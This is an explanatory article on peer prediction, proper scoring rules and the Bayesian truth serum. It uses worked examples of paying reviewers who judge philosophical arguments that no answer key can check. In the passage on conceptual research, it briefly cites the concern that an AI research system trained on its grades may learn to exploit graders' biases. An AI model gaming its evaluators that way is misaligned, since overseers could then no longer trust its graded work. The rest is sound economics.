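# Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum: paying for honest judgments that cannot be checked

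## Why judgments without an answer key are hard to pay for

Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum are methods of paying people for judgments that nobody can check. A reviewer examines something, gives an opinion of it, and is paid according to how that opinion relates to other reviewers' opinions. Economists and computer scientists have worked on such methods since the early 2000s for use in product ratings, surveys, data labelling and the refereeing of papers. They call the general problem information elicitation without verification, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 mechanisms for it. Ground truth here means an independent, checkable correct answer that a payer could use to score a reviewer's opinion.

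### Effort and honesty

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which introduced peer prediction, starts from two difficulties in collecting opinions. Forming a careful opinion takes time, and the benefit goes to other people. People may also prefer to state an opinion they don't hold, out of kindness, fear of retaliation, a stake in the outcome or concern for how their real opinion will look.

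A flat fee per report solves neither problem, and it can make the first one worse. At Slashdot, a news site whose users earned points for rating comments, the staff noticed that some ratings came in faster than anyone could have read the comments, which they called "vote dumping". Lehmann argues that if a careful look takes an amount of effort c, and the reward is the same with or without it, then any c above zero makes the careful look irrational. That holds for a reviewer who cares only about the money, but many people care about other things. Miller and colleagues report that in a large sample from 1999, more than half of eBay transactions drew feedback, which nobody had to give. Still, a payer with no answer key has trouble telling the conscientious reports from the dumped ones.

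### Taste, hidden truths and late truths

An answer key can be missing for different reasons. Sometimes no correct answer exists. For example, whether a restaurant's decor is pleasant is a matter of taste, so a payer can learn at most what diners really think of it.

In other cases a fact exists, but the payer cannot observe it. Participants in a drug trial, for example, know whether they drank alcohol during the trial, but the researchers don't. Policy questions are harder still, because nobody knows the answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked skilled forecasters how much various government measures would change the number of deaths from COVID-19. A country either adopts a mask mandate at a given moment or does not, so we can observe only one of the two death tolls and can never measure the difference between them.

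Some answers arrive too late to pay on. Karger and colleagues give the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. In Lehmann's variant, a firm asks an employee for the probability that it will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The employee collects only if the firm survives, so her best answer is zero, whatever she believes. Miller and colleagues warn about outcomes that the reviewer controls. For example, a member of an admissions committee who can veto a candidate can make her own negative rating come true.

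A philosophical argument is sound when its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. A logician can often check whether the conclusion follows, but the premises are harder to check. For example, no experiment will settle whether a perfect copy of a person would be that same person. On the ordinary view such a premise is still true or false, so the soundness of the argument is a hidden truth. Someone who holds that moral claims merely express attitudes would class arguments about morality as matters of taste. Critics sometimes find a flaw, such as an equivocation, decades later, but a payer can't know in advance when that will happen.

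In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith attributes scientists' good record of judging work in their own fields to experiments and formal methods such as proof. He defines "conceptual research" as work that cannot be evaluated by those methods. Relativity does not count, however much conceptual thinking it took, because mathematics and observation could test it. Work that resembles philosophy does count, and Carlsmith thinks people have a worse record of evaluating it. He is interested in AI systems that do research, where the quality of grading matters because developers can train a system directly on its grades, and it may then learn to exploit the graders' biases. He also observes that experts disagree about which existing research on AI safety is any good. Their disagreement does not show whether a correct answer exists, but it does mean that a payer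 who wants to use an expert's verdict as the answer key must first choose the expert.

### Signals, reports and equilibrium

A reviewer's *signal* is what she privately concludes after examining an item, for example "this argument fails". Her *report* is what she tells the payer. Forming a signal takes effort, the amount c above, but reporting takes almost none, and she can send a report without having a signal. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes the designer's task as getting people to choose to make that effort and then report their signal truthfully.

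Most of the mechanisms also assume a *common prior*, meaning that before looking at the item, all reviewers hold the same beliefs about how many items are good and how often a careful reader gets them right. Their beliefs then differ only because they receive different signals. This is a strong assumption. Miller and colleagues themselves mention a funding agency that opens a programme on a new topic, where each referee will start with a different guess about the quality of the first proposals. Lehmann points to public datasets in which respondents' priors often differ greatly.

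In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every reviewer follows some rule for turning signals into reports, and none of them could expect to earn more by switching to another rule while the others keep to theirs. It is called "Bayesian" because each reviewer must work out her expectations from her own signal, without seeing anyone else's. There can be more than one equilibrium. Driving on the right and driving on the left are both ordinary Nash equilibria, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch sides. Honest reporting can likewise be one of several equilibria.

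For that reason, the kind of guarantee a mechanism offers matters. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) calls a mechanism truthful if honest reporting is an equilibrium, and dominantly truthful if honesty maximizes a person's expected payment whatever the others do. When the truth will become known, a payer can make a mechanism dominantly truthful by scoring each report against the truth, and Lehmann advises doing so whenever possible.

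### Proper scoring rules

Proper scoring rules are the tool for scoring forecasts against a known outcome, and peer prediction and related methods borrow heavily from them. A scoring rule takes a probability forecast and the actual outcome, and returns a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster who believes Q expects at least as high a score from announcing Q as from announcing anything else, and strictly proper if every other announcement has a lower expected score.

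Two strictly proper rules matter most here. Let p₁, …, pₘ be the probabilities the forecaster announces for the m possible outcomes, and let i be the outcome that occurs.

- Logarithmic rule: score = ln pᵢ
- Quadratic rule, or Brier score: score = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + … + pₘ²) − 1

Both scores are zero for a forecast that gave the actual outcome probability 1, and negative otherwise.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8 and may announce any probability r. Her expected logarithmic score is 0.8 ln r + 0.2 ln(1 − r). Raising r slightly increases her score at a rate of 1/r if it rains and lowers it at a rate of 1/(1 − r) if it stays dry. At r = 0.8 those rates are 1.25 and 5. Weighted by her beliefs, both equal 1 (0.8 × 1.25 and 0.2 × 5), so she gains nothing by moving r in either direction. At any other r the weighted rates differ, and she can raise her expected score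 by moving r towards 0.8. Under the quadratic rule, announcing r instead of 0.8 lowers her expected score by 2(r − 0.8)².

| Announced chance of rain | Expected logarithmic score | Expected quadratic score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.592 | −0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | −0.526 | −0.34 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 (honest) | −0.500 | −0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | −0.545 | −0.34 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | −0.40 | 0.80 |

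The last column shows the linear score, which pays the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. She does best under this rule by claiming to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery single it out as improper despite its intuitive appeal.

A payer can multiply a proper score by any positive constant, or add a constant to it, and honesty will still be the best strategy. Miller and colleagues add a constant to keep payments from going negative, so that people are willing to take part. They multiply the score to make an informed report worth more than an uninformed one by at least the effort cost c. A large enough multiplier can also outweigh a conflict of interest, provided the payer can set an upper bound on what a biased report is worth to the reviewer.

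These results apply to someone who maximizes expected money. For people who dislike risk, theorists suggest paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a quadratic rule of this kind with a prize of $8. The experimenters told students the odds that a red urn was in play, so they knew what an honest answer would be. With true odds of 0.8, an honest report wins 84% of the time, a report of 0.7 wins 83%, and a report of 0.6 wins 80%. Such small penalties are easy to ignore, and students who saw these chances of winning shaded their reports towards one half. In the same researchers' 2020 working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, the error rate among participants with full information exceeded 40%, and only 15% told the truth consistently. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld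 the chances of winning. Even with an answer key, then, a strictly proper rule does not guarantee that people report honestly.

### A batch of arguments, half of them flawed

Suppose a payer has a large batch of philosophical arguments. Half are sound, and half are flawed but persuasive. A reviewer who reads carefully concludes "sound" for 85% of the sound arguments and 45% of the flawed ones. These numbers come from Miller and colleagues, who used them for products of high and low quality; the arithmetic is the same for arguments. All reviewers know these figures (the common prior). Each reads alone, so if we already know whether an argument is sound, knowing one reviewer's conclusion doesn't help us predict another's.

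The share of readings that end in "sound" is

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65.

Of 1,000 careful readings, then, 650 end in a verdict of "sound", which is right in 425 cases and wrong in 225. The other 350 end in a verdict of "flawed", which is right in 275 cases and wrong in 75.

If an answer key did exist, the payer could ask each reviewer for the probability that the argument is sound and score her answer with the logarithmic rule. A reviewer who skips the reading can only say 0.5 and scores −0.693. One who reads carefully will say 0.65 after finding no flaw (425/650) or 0.21 after finding one (75/350), and averages −0.601. Careful reading therefore raises her average score by 0.092 points. If it takes $20 of her time, the payer must offer more than $217 per point to make it worth her while. The rate has to be this high, even with an answer key, because her judgment is unreliable even after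 a careful reading.

With no key, the payer has only other reviewers' reports to go on. What matters then is what a reviewer should expect a peer, meaning another reviewer of the same argument, to say. Someone who has found a flaw gives the argument a 0.214 chance of being sound after all. If the peer reads carefully and reports honestly, the chance that the peer says "sound" is

0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 ≈ 0.54.

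Someone who has found no flaw puts the chance of soundness at 0.654, and the same sum gives

0.654 × 0.85 + 0.346 × 0.45 ≈ 0.71.

The reviewer who found a flaw still thinks it more likely than not that her peer will say "sound", but she puts the probability at 0.54, when she would have put it at 0.71 if she had found nothing. Peer prediction works by turning that difference into a payment.

### Honest reports and correct ones

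A report is honest if it matches the reviewer's signal, and correct if it matches the argument's actual quality. In the example, even if every reviewer is careful and honest, 300 of the 1,000 reports will be wrong, and more than a third of the "sound" verdicts will be on flawed arguments. A dishonest report can also be correct. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong but reports "flawed" because she dislikes the author's school is lying, and she will be right about 35% of the time.

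Payment can motivate a reviewer to read more closely, which may improve her signal, and to report that signal honestly, but it cannot give her an ability she lacks. If the flawed arguments were persuasive enough to fool 60% of careful readers instead of 45%, a majority of honest reports would endorse them, and recruiting more reviewers would only make that outcome more certain. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about such shared errors in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that much AI safety research consists of tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is "systematically flawed".

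## Scoring a report by how well it predicts a peer

### Paying for agreement

The simplest way to pay without an answer key is *output agreement*, as computer scientists call it, which gives two reviewers the same argument and pays both if their verdicts match. In the running example, this gives a reviewer who has found a flaw a reason to hide it, though she is the one the payer most needs to hear from. She expects an honest peer to say "sound" with probability 0.54 and "flawed" with probability 0.46. If a match pays $10, she earns $4.60 on average by reporting the flaw and $5.40 by hiding it. Peers who reason the same way will also hide the flaws they find, so a verdict of "flawed" will never match.

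This depends on how persuasive the flaws are. If flawed arguments fooled 40% of careful readers instead of 45%, a reviewer who found a flaw would put the chance of her peer saying "sound" at 0.49, and she would earn slightly more on average by reporting honestly. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call beliefs *self-dominating* when people think the observation a peer is most likely to have made is the same as their own. They prove that output agreement then makes honesty an equilibrium. Their examples are counting the customers in one restaurant at a given time and measuring the temperature at a given place.

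Researchers also use output agreement for harder judgments. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) needed marks for student essays on blockchain, carbon capture and gene editing. They recruited 309 graders with a master's degree or doctorate, and excluded 23 who failed a comprehension check. Each grader scored five essays from 0 to 10, and most essays went to three or four graders. The researchers paid graders $15 plus a chance of a $10 bonus, and told them this chance would rise if their scores resembled those of others grading the same essays.

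The bonus was meant to make the graders consistent. But if a grader who knows gene editing spots an error in a fluent essay and expects the others to miss it, the bonus gives her a reason to mark the essay as if she had missed it too. Contractor and Reyes note that their human graders may have had limited expertise in such technical subjects. All the graders worked under the same bonus, so we can't tell whether it changed any scores, and a chance of $10 is a fairly weak incentive.

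Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, conclude that paying people for agreement gets them to reveal their *common knowledge*, which is what all of them know, know that the others know, and so on without end. They studied output agreement because it had worked so well in practice. In the ESP Game, two players see the same picture, type words for it, and score when both have typed the same word. The game has collected labels for more than 100 million images. Waggoner and Chen prove that for any question with a single correct answer given one's evidence, the payer can reward agreement so that answering from common knowledge is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone does worse. Two people looking at a photograph of a dog have common knowledge that it shows a dog, but may not have common knowledge of its breed. Similarly, readers of a philosophical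 argument have common knowledge of its topic and style, but not of an equivocation that only some of them have noticed.

Players can end up giving reports that are worse than common knowledge alone would produce. In an example from the same paper, a hidden symbol is a star in state 1 (probability 0.40) and a triangle in states 2 and 3 (0.35 and 0.25). Ann can tell whether state 1 holds, so she always knows the symbol. Bob can tell only whether state 3 holds, and if it doesn't, he thinks a star is more likely. When Ann knows that the symbol is a triangle, she gives state 2 a 58% chance, and in state 2 an honest Bob will say "star", so she says "star" too. Bob can foresee this, so he always says "star", even in state 3. They agree in every state, although common knowledge favours the triangle by 60 to 40 and Ann always knows the right answer.

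### From a verdict to a forecast

Miller and colleagues also compare each reviewer with a peer, but they don't reward her for matching. Their method has four steps.

1. The payer picks a peer for each reviewer.
2. Each reviewer privately reports "sound" or "flawed", and nothing else.
3. The payer uses the reviewer's report to forecast the peer's. If she reported "sound", the forecast gives a 0.71 chance that the peer says "sound". If she reported "flawed", it gives 0.54.
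4. The payer looks at what the peer actually reported, and scores the forecast with a strictly proper scoring rule.

With the logarithmic rule, the scores are as follows.

| Reviewer's report | Forecast that the peer says "sound" | Score if the peer says "sound" | Score if the peer says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sound" | 0.71 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "flawed" | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.77 |

A reviewer who has found a flaw believes that her peer will say "sound" with probability 0.54. Her expected scores are

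honest "flawed": 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.77) ≈ −0.69

false "sound": 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) ≈ −0.75

Saying "sound" still gives her the best score if the peer says it too. But her score is much lower if the peer says "flawed", which she thinks is fairly likely because she found a flaw herself. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong expects to score −0.60 by answering honestly and about 0.06 less by falsely saying "flawed". Neither reviewer has to do this arithmetic, as long as they trust the payer to do it properly and their peers to be honest.

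The general proof is short. Suppose the peer reports honestly. Let g(n | s) be the probability that a reviewer with signal s gives to the peer's reporting n. If she reports a, the payer scores the forecast g(· | a), and her expected score is

Σₙ g(n | s) × R(n, g(· | a)),

where R(n, q) is the score of forecast q when the peer reports n. This is the expected score of a forecaster who believes g(· | s) and announces g(· | a). Because R is strictly proper, she does best if the forecast announced for her is the one she believes, and reporting a = s achieves this. If every other report would produce a different forecast, honesty is her only best choice. The same reasoning applies to every reviewer, so honest reporting by all of them is a strict Nash equilibrium. The proof starts from an honest peer, however, and does not rule out other equilibria.

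### Covering the cost of reading

As with an answer key, the payer can multiply the scores to make reading worth a reviewer's time, provided the other reviewers read and report honestly. In the example, a reviewer who skips the reading does best by always saying "sound", which averages −0.656. One who reads and reports honestly averages −0.632. The gain is only 0.024 points, compared with 0.092 with an answer key, because a peer's verdict is a noisy substitute for the truth. If reading takes $20 of her time, the payer must offer about $830 per point instead of $217.

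Adding the smallest constant that prevents negative payments produces this schedule, rounded to the nearest $5:

| Reviewer's report | Peer says "sound" | Peer says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| "sound" | $750 | $0 |
| "flawed" | $515 | $395 |

An honest reviewer would collect about $505 on average for $20 of work. The payer can reduce this without changing her incentives by subtracting any sum that depends only on her peer's report, since she can't influence that report. Subtracting $515 whenever the peer says "sound" leaves $235 for agreeing on "sound", $395 for agreeing on "flawed", and nothing for disagreeing. The average payment falls to about $175.

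In this form, the scheme is output agreement with unequal prizes. Honesty is the best choice as long as the prize for agreeing on "flawed" is between 1.15 and 2.47 times the prize for agreeing on "sound". Ordinary output agreement fails here because its two prizes are equal.

Miller and colleagues describe another way to save money. With three or more reviewers, the payer can charge each one the amount of another reviewer's score, as long as she can't affect that score. The scores then cost the payer nothing in total, and he can add a flat fee for the work. Some reviewers will lose money on their scores, so he may have to collect deposits in advance.

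### Reviewers who dislike risk

The analysis so far assumes that reviewers care only about their average payment. With the cheaper prizes, a reviewer who has found a flaw has a 54% chance of $235 if she says "sound" and a 46% chance of $395 if she reports the flaw. Reporting the flaw pays more on average, but if she values $395 less than 1.15 times as much as $235, she will say "sound".

If the payer knows how she values money, he can adjust the payments to compensate. Otherwise, he can pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, though the students Danz and colleagues tested often misreported under such a scheme. He can also score her against several peers and pay the average, which removes the luck of being paired with a careless or eccentric peer. The uncertainty about the argument itself remains, because the same persuasive flaw may fool most of the peers.

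### Signals that predict other signals

The proof requires different reports to produce different forecasts. Miller and colleagues call the condition behind this *stochastic relevance*, which requires that each signal a reviewer might receive lead her to a different belief about what her peer will report. They show that the condition fails only by coincidence. In the example, it would fail if flawed arguments convinced 85% of careful readers, just as sound ones do. Both forecasts would then be 0.85, and what she reported would make no difference.

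The two forecasts are unlikely to be exactly equal, but rewarding careful reading is expensive even when they are only close. If flawed arguments fooled 60% of readers, the forecasts would be 0.67 and 0.75, and the payer would have to offer about $4,750 per point to cover the same $20 of reading. Paying people to look for errors therefore costs more when the errors are more persuasive.

The condition also fails if a report is scored against something the reporter's signal doesn't help predict. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had language models design incentives for a university where a student's performance depends on ability, course difficulty and chance. One proposed scheme was meant to make graders honest through a form of peer prediction. It scored each grader against a residual that was calculated without her own data and was statistically independent of her signal. Seeing the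 student's work therefore didn't help her predict the residual, and her best policy was to report the average she had expected beforehand. In a small test case, that constant report scored −1.130 and honest grading scored −1.348. An AI reviewer within the project rejected the scheme.

No payment rule can get around a failure of stochastic relevance. Waggoner and Chen imagine an expert who can distinguish two cases that look identical to everyone else. Suppose only one reviewer knows enough modal logic to tell whether a proof is valid. The other reviewers will report the same thing either way, so whichever report pays her best when the proof is valid also pays her best when it is invalid. She may still tell the truth, but the payer can't pay her strictly more for the truth than for a lie in both cases. From this, Waggoner and Chen conclude that no mechanism can make honesty strictly best for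 every possible group of reviewers if its payments don't depend on what the reviewers know and believe.

Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, showed that knowing the reviewers' beliefs would not have helped with the expert. If two of a person's signals lead to the same beliefs about everyone else's, then any given report has the same expected payment after either signal, whatever the payer knows. They also showed that this is the only obstacle when the payer knows the prior. Their generalized version of peer prediction uses a reviewer's report to forecast all the other reports jointly, and it makes honesty a strict equilibrium whenever stochastic relevance holds. Because the forecast is joint, a signal that reveals nothing about any single peer can still satisfy this condition if it helps predict, say, whether two peers will agree.

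### A prior that the payer must know

The payer had to know that half the arguments were sound, and how often careful readers get each kind right, to turn "flawed" into a forecast of 0.54. Suppose the reviewers know that 90% of this batch is sound, but he still assumes 50%. A reviewer who finds a flaw now expects her peer to say "sound" with probability 0.73. The payer will score her on a forecast of 0.54 if she says "flawed" and 0.71 if she says "sound". Since 0.71 is much closer to what she believes, she says "sound".

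Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. For example, a site could sort its products into nine types, according to whether roughly 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of users rated them highly, and count the products in each. This works only if the earlier ratings were honest. If an item is of a new kind with no history, or reviewers have private reasons to disagree with the payer's estimate, Miller and colleagues propose asking reviewers for their prior beliefs as well as their verdicts. The payer should ask for these beliefs before reviewers see the item, because afterwards they may unconsciously mix what they just learned into their answer. Differences in taste also require more modelling. If economists on a panel tend to favour economics proposals, the payer needs separate estimates for economists and for everyone else.

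Faltings and colleagues prove that a payer who asks only for verdicts can't do without the prior if reviewers may hold any prior at all. The running example shows why. Suppose one reviewer starts out believing that half the arguments are sound and finds a flaw, while another starts out believing that only 13% are sound and finds nothing wrong. Both now give the argument a 0.21 chance of being sound, and both expect a peer to say "sound" with probability 0.54. If the payment rule ignores their priors, each report has the same expected payment for both reviewers. The same report is therefore best for both, even though it is a lie for one of them.

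The payer can avoid this result by asking for more than a verdict. In Zhang and Chen's "knowledge-free" mechanism, the reviewers supply the forecasts. Everyone gives a verdict, then sees one other person's verdict and forecasts those of the remaining reviewers. Each person is paid more when her own forecast is accurate and when the forecast by whoever saw her verdict is accurate, so she loses money by misleading that person. The mechanism needs at least three reviewers, a common prior and a slightly stronger form of stochastic relevance. The forecasts are also a lot of work, since with ten reviewers, each would have to give probabilities for all 256 combinations of the eight verdicts she hasn't seen.

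### The peer truth serum

Faltings and colleagues ask reviewers only for the verdict, and assume limits on what reviewers believe. In their *peer truth serum*, the payer publishes the share of each answer among the reports so far. A reviewer whose report matches her peer's receives a constant divided by the published share of that answer, so agreement on a rare answer pays more. They designed the mechanism for repeated reports on a single phenomenon, such as air pollution. For a batch of arguments, the payer could calculate the shares from verdicts on earlier, similar arguments.

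Suppose the published shares are 65% "sound" and 35% "flawed", and C is $114. A match on "sound" pays $175, and one on "flawed" pays $325. A reviewer who has found a flaw expects about $150 from reporting it and about $94 from saying "sound". Someone who hasn't read the argument expects $114 whichever verdict she gives. If the payer subtracts $114 from every payment, a reviewer who guesses earns nothing on average, and one who reads and reports honestly earns $20, which just covers her time.

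The payer no longer needs to know how often readers are fooled, or how far a reviewer's beliefs move when she finds a flaw, so confident and diffident reviewers can take part together. The method still assumes that reviewers share a prior close to the published shares, and that their beliefs are *self-predicting*, meaning that when a reviewer observes an answer, the probability she gives to her peer having observed it rises by a larger proportion than the probability of any other answer. With two possible verdicts, the second assumption holds whenever finding a flaw makes a reviewer think it more likely that her peer has found one.

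This method can fail when there are three verdicts. Suppose that finding a minor flaw raises a reviewer's estimate that her peer will report a minor flaw from 30% to 50%, and her estimate that the peer will report a fatal flaw from 2% to 6%. The first estimate rises by two-thirds while the second triples, so she earns more on average by reporting a fatal flaw that she hasn't found.

In the two-verdict example, honesty is best as long as the published share of "sound" lies between 0.54 and 0.71, the two forecasts from the original method. Outside that range, reviewers will misreport. If the payer starts with a share of 0.50, all reviewers will say "sound", even those who found flaws, until the share passes 0.54. Faltings and colleagues call such reports "helpful" because they move the published shares towards what the reviewers believe. If those beliefs are more accurate than the published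 shares, the published shares eventually converge on the true ones. That may be good enough for measuring pollution across a city. But a payer who wants to know whether a particular argument is sound learns nothing from the early reports, since every reviewer would have said "sound" whatever she found.

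## The Bayesian truth serum

The peer truth serum needs published shares that are close to what reviewers believe, and a payer with a new kind of item has none to publish. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, Prelec (2004) showed how to get the benchmark from the respondents themselves. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what percentage of the others will give each possible answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted. The payer does not need to estimate anyone's prior, but the respondents must still have a common prior.

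### The formula

Suppose a very large group answers a question with m possible answers. Let x̄ₖ be the share of people who give answer k, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share (the average of the logarithms, converted back). Someone who answers k and predicts the shares y₁, …, yₘ receives

information score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

prediction score = x̄₁ ln(y₁ / x̄₁) + … + x̄ₘ ln(yₘ / x̄ₘ)

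total score = information score + α × prediction score.

If 30% of people give an answer and the average prediction was 20%, that answer has an information score of ln 1.5, or +0.41. If 70% give an answer and the average prediction was 80%, its score is −0.13. The prediction score is the logarithmic rule again, shifted so that a perfect forecast scores zero and any other scores less. The weight α, which can be any positive number, sets how much the forecast counts relative to the answer.

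### Why a minority view can be the best bet

In the running example, a reviewer who has found a flaw expects 46% of her peers to say "flawed", so by her own estimate she is in a minority. But she knows that the peers who found nothing will predict only 29%. The group's average prediction will therefore fall between 29% and 46%, below her own estimate, so she should expect "flawed" to be more common than predicted. She expects 54% to say "sound", while the average prediction will fall between 54% and 71%, so she should expect "sound" to be less common than predicted.

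Under the Bayesian truth serum, a rater has to guess which verdict will be more common than the others expect, rather than which verdict most people would give, as in output agreement. Her best guess is the verdict supported by evidence that she has and some of the others lack.

This reasoning requires people to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Psychologists have found that people do this, and call it the false consensus effect. In *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (2019), Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues point out that the effect can be consistent with correct Bayesian updating, despite its name.

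### The running example with a large group

Suppose thousands of reviewers read each argument, and all of them report and predict honestly.

| | If the argument is flawed | If the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Share saying "flawed" | 55% | 15% |
| Average prediction for "flawed" | 37% | 31% |
| Information score for "flawed" | +0.38 | −0.73 |
| Share saying "sound" | 45% | 85% |
| Average prediction for "sound" | 61% | 68% |
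| Information score for "sound" | −0.30 | +0.22 |

(The average predictions don't add up to 100% because they are geometric means.) A reviewer who has found a flaw gives the argument a 0.79 chance of being flawed, so she expects

honest "flawed": 0.79 × 0.38 + 0.21 × (−0.73) ≈ +0.15

false "sound": 0.79 × (−0.30) + 0.21 × 0.22 ≈ −0.19

One who has found nothing expects +0.04 for saying "sound" and −0.34 for inventing a flaw.

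With α = 1, a reviewer who skips the reading does best by saying "sound" and predicting 65%, for an average total score of −0.13. Honest readers average zero. To make up for $20 worth of reading, the payer must therefore offer about $150 per point, compared with $830 when he compared each reviewer with a single peer and $217 when he had an answer key. The rate is higher with the key because a reviewer who hasn't read the argument can play safe by announcing a probability of 0.5, whereas under the serum she must commit to a verdict. An honest reviewer can still score as low as −0.95 when she reports a flaw in a sound argument, and the payer would have to add about $143 to every payment to spare her a loss.

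### The theorem and its proof

Prelec assumes an infinitely large group with a common prior. He also assumes that signals are independent once we know the state of the world, and that two people draw the same inference about that state if and only if they have the same signal. His theorem has three parts.

1. For any positive α, answering and predicting honestly is a strict equilibrium.
2. Expected information scores are at least as high when everyone is honest as in any other equilibrium.
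3. If α = 1, all the scores sum to zero, and an honest person's total is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true state, plus a constant that is the same for everyone.

The state here means how an infinite honest group would divide. In the running example, this settles whether the argument is sound, because only sound arguments divide readers 85 to 15. When an argument is flawed, reviewers who found the flaw gave the true state a probability of 0.79, and those who missed it gave it 0.35. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.82, as do the reviewers' total scores of +0.37 and −0.45. So the serum puts these reviewers in the same order, with the same gap between their scores, as the logarithmic rule would if the payer had an answer key.

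In other cases, people can predict the division of opinion well without judging the truth well. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, give the example of economists forecasting inflation. The economist who best predicts how many colleagues expect high inflation is not necessarily the one who best forecasts inflation.

Honest predictions are easy to prove optimal. One person in an infinite group cannot change the shares, and her prediction has no effect on her information score, so she simply faces a proper scoring rule. The proof for answers takes more work. Suppose someone with signal s gives the answer that belongs to signal k. Applying Bayes' rule to the information score shows that she expects to lose

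D(state) − D(peer),

where D is what a forecaster would expect to lose under the logarithmic rule by announcing the beliefs of someone with signal k when she holds those of someone with signal s. D(state) is that loss for forecasts of the state, and D(peer) is the loss for forecasts of one peer's answer. For the reviewer who hides a flaw, D(state) is 0.41 and D(peer) is 0.07. The difference of 0.34 is the gap between +0.15 and −0.19.

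The difference can't be negative. A peer's answer is only a noisy indication of the state, so two people can't disagree more about that answer than they do about the state. The difference is positive whenever the two signals lead to different beliefs about the state. Both results hold for any number of possible answers, so a reviewer who has found a minor flaw has no reason to call it fatal, as she might under the peer truth serum.

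Kong and Schoenebeck give a short proof of the second part in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. They show that an honest person's expected information score equals the mutual information between her signal and the state, given one peer's signal. *Mutual information* measures how much learning one thing improves our forecasts of another, on average, under the logarithmic rule. In the running example, a careful reading carries 0.092 points of information about the argument, the same as its value with an answer key. Subtracting the 0.015 points it carries about one peer's reading leaves 0.077, the average information score of an honest reader.

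Lying, guessing and merging two answers into one are all ways of processing a signal, and processing can't add information about the state. So no other equilibrium can produce a higher average information score than the truthful one. With α = 1, respondents' total scores sum to zero in every equilibrium, so a payer who wants honesty to earn the group the most should set α below 1.

People earn exactly as much as they would for honesty if everyone who finds a flaw says "sound" and everyone else says "flawed", because the reports carry the same information. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a payer who doesn't know the prior can't design a mechanism that always pays more for honesty than for this swap. Swapped reports on a mostly sound batch can look identical to honest reports on a mostly flawed one. They consider such relabelling unnatural and risky, and it takes as much effort as honesty.

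### Experts on human survival

One of Prelec's examples is a survey of experts on whether humanity will survive past the year 2100. The serum seems well suited to this question because the payer can't wait for the outcome, but whether it works depends on its assumptions.

Without a common prior, an honest answer can have a lower expected score than a dishonest one. Suppose a pessimist on the panel expects 30% of her colleagues to be pessimists, but thinks they have all read the same alarming articles and will predict 40%. Because she thinks they overestimate pessimism, she expects to score about ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 for reporting it and ln(0.70/0.60) = +0.15 for claiming to be an optimist. Under a common prior, this case could not arise, because her estimate could differ from her colleagues' only on account of her own opinion. But real experts often have theories about what their colleagues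 get wrong, including how they misjudge one another's opinions.

The assumption that people with the same opinion draw the same inference is just as demanding. One pessimist may rely on well-known facts about nuclear arsenals and assume that many colleagues have reached the same conclusion. Another may rely on her own calculation, which she expects nobody has repeated. The two should make very different predictions about how many colleagues agree with them, even though they give the same answer.

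When reviewers judge arguments, this problem affects those the payer most wants to hear from. Suppose a reviewer finds a subtle equivocation and realises that nearly everyone will miss it. She expects only 10% of her peers to say "flawed", all of them for more ordinary reasons, and she expects the peers who found nothing to predict the usual 29%. She therefore expects to score about −1.11 for "flawed" and about +0.26 for "sound", so she does best to hide the flaw.

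The remedy is to offer more specific answers. *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) describes how Prelec would survey a population of experts and non-experts. The survey would offer four answers, so that an expert's "yes" counts separately from a layperson's. Similarly, a reviewer could choose "flawed, in a way most readers will miss". If she expects 3% to choose this and the others predict 1%, she again earns more by answering honestly. But each extra answer gives respondents another share to predict, and the payer has to think of the categories in advance.

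The serum also assumes that peers answer honestly, though it can still work if some lie. Suppose half of the pessimists call themselves optimists to avoid looking alarmist. If everyone foresees this, the predicted and reported shares of pessimists both fall by half, so the remaining pessimists score no lower for answering honestly. If only one pessimist foresees it, she will expect her honest answer to score 0.69 lower (the natural logarithm of 2), and she may hide her view too.

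The theorem also assumes an infinite number of respondents, and there may not be many experts on human survival. Prelec gave a version of the formula for finite groups and said that honesty remains an equilibrium if the group is large enough, but how large depends on the prior, which the payer doesn't know. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, Witkowski and Parkes (2014) constructed a case with three people in which someone with a good experience expects a total score of −0.45 for reporting it and +0.30 for lying.

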